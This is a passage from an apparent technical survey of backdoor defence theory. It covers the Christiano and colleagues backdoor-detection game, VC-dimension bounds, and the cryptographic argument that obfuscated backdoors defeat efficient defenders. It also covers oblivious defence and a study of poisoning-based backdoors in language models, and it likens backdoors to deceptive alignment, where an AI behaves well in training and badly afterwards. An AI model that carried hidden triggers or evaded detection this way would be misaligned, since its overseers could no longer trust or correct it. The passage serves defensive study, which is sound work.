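The bank still has to know the range of each allowance, which depends on the largest payoff over all of $V$. The largest payoff is easy to find if a thief's gain rises with the amount. The range can be difficult to find for arbitrary payoffs on a billion vectors, as Roussillon and Loiseau acknowledge.

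### A game about altered detectors

NP-hardness of ERM doesn't rule out every efficient defence, since the defender might use a different method. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses cryptography to give an example in which all efficient methods fail, although a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always succeed. The attacker in this example puts a backdoor in the detector instead of disguising an attack. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers, and almost normally on all others.

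The game uses a class $H$ of yes/no functions on inputs of $n$ bits.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $P$ over the inputs and an original function $f$ in $H$.
2. A trigger $x^*$ comes from a random draw from $P$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ in $H$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from $P$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

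Here ε limits the attacker, whereas in the earlier sections it was the defender's excess error. The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw random inputs and run it on them. The class is ε-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The trigger must be random for the defender to have a chance. An attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that differ on a single input and randomly choose which to call the original. The defender could not tell the normal function from the altered one. For the same reason, the attacker must choose $f$ before learning the trigger $x^*$. Suppose each function in the class flags exactly one input. An attacker who already knew $x^*$ could let $f$ flag only $x^*$ and let $f^*$ flag only some other random input. To the defender, $f^*$ with the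 trigger would look just like an ordinary function with a random input, so even a class of VC dimension 1 would be indefensible.

The defender gets a specific input to judge because examining the function alone may not be enough to detect a backdoor. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient defender who has only the model.

### With unlimited computation, VC dimension decides

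Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ means "equal up to constant factors" and $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$. The defender can therefore win reliably when ε is much smaller than $1/d$, and otherwise not.

The defender tries to predict the label that the original function would have given an input. It draws $m-1$ random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and predicts from these examples. If the prediction disagrees with the received function's output, that suggests a trigger. A prediction method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an error rate of at most $d/m$.

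One prediction isn't reliable enough, because the sample may include an input the attacker changed. The defender chooses $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which keeps the chance of including such an input to at most 1/5. It then repeats the procedure $r$ times with new samples and takes a majority vote.

If the function is the altered one, the vote can be wrong only if at least a quarter of the predictions used a sample with a changed input, or at least a quarter are wrong because the method sometimes errs. The first has probability at most $e^{-r/200}$, which vanishes as $r$ grows. The second has probability at most $4d/m$, since the trigger is a random input independent of $f$. If the function is the original, the vote is wrong with probability at most $2d/m$. Averaged over the coin toss, the defender's probability of losing is at most about $3d/m$, which is less than $15d\varepsilon$.

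For threshold rules with $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the defender draws 2,000 inputs for each prediction and loses at most about 0.15% of the time. More data for each prediction wouldn't necessarily help, because a larger sample is more likely to include changed inputs.

No defence can do much better. Suppose $d$ inputs that the class shatters are equally likely and $f$ labels them at random. If the attacker changes only the trigger's label, the labelling is still random, so the defender can only guess. This attack needs $\varepsilon\ge 1/d$. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the attacker can put most of the probability on one input and a little on each of the others, and the defender must guess in a fraction of games of order $d\varepsilon$.

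### What an efficient defender can do

The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth method takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use it to make the predictions instead, and the rest of the argument still holds. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is below some polynomially small limit.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* shows that defence can also be easier than learning for decision trees with a polynomial number of leaves, when all inputs are equally likely. The defender runs the tree once and counts the questions on the path to the leaf. A leaf at depth $k$ receives a share $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches depth $k$ in the original tree and $k^*$ in the altered one, at least a share $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of inputs reaches both of these leaves, and the trees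 disagree on all of them. That share can't exceed ε, so at least one of the two leaves must be deep. A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, so reaching one is evidence of a trigger.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$. A defender who treats any input that reaches depth 20 or more as a trigger loses less than 0.1% of the time and uses no examples. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone.

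### Why polynomial-size circuits defeat efficient defenders

A Boolean circuit computes its output by combining bits with simple operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Circuits of polynomial size can represent practically anything a computer can work out quickly, including the output of a neural network. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against such circuits.

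One assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They make it possible to build pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. The other assumption is that an efficient algorithm can rewrite circuits so that, when two circuits behave the same way, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers call this indistinguishability obfuscation, and Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from well-studied assumptions in 2021.

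The proof places an intermediate circuit between the original and the altered one. The intermediate circuit gives the same output as the original on every input, so a defender who could tell those two apart would break the obfuscation. It differs from the altered circuit only at the trigger, where the correct output looks like a random bit to any efficient observer, so detecting that difference would mean breaking the pseudorandom function. Since the assumptions rule out both, the defender can't distinguish the original from the altered circuit either.

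The altered circuit differs from the original on a single input, so $\varepsilon=2^{-n}$. The VC dimension $d$ of polynomial-size circuits grows only polynomially with $n$, so $d\varepsilon$ is tiny and a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. The efficient defender can label as many random inputs as it has time for, so only computation limits it, not data.

Christiano and colleagues leave open the case of logarithmic-depth circuits, which are simpler but still hard to learn under a common cryptographic assumption.

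### Defenders with more information, and weaker attackers

The impossibility result is for the worst case, and a defender with the secret key could win easily. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the intended application, comparing a backdoored function to an AI system that behaves well in training and badly once it detects signs that training is over. Nobody draws the trigger at random in such a system, and training new models to vote on the answer could reproduce the original problem. But developers can observe the whole training process, which might help them as the key would help the defender.

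Sometimes a defender can make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for models whose correct outputs have a suitable mathematical structure. For instance, if the correct function $g$ is linear, then $g(x)=g(x+z)-g(z)$ for any $z$. Instead of running the model on $x$, the defender can pick $z$ at random, run the model on $x+z$ and $z$, and subtract the second output from the first. Each input looks random, so the model is probably right on both even if $x$ is a trigger. The defender doesn't need to see the model's code, but does need to know that the correct answers have this structure.

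An attacker who can only influence the labels in the training data is weaker than one who chooses the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such an attacker can't gain a cryptographic advantage. For the backdoor to work, training has to turn labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers, so the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule that defines them. A defender who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it again and recover the rule with the same accuracy. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by influencing labels either.

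Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depend on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the rule required solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance. The argument assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labeled examples of triggers. Access to the model doesn't provide these, and an attacker who rarely uses triggers can make them hard to collect, so that data limits the defender again.
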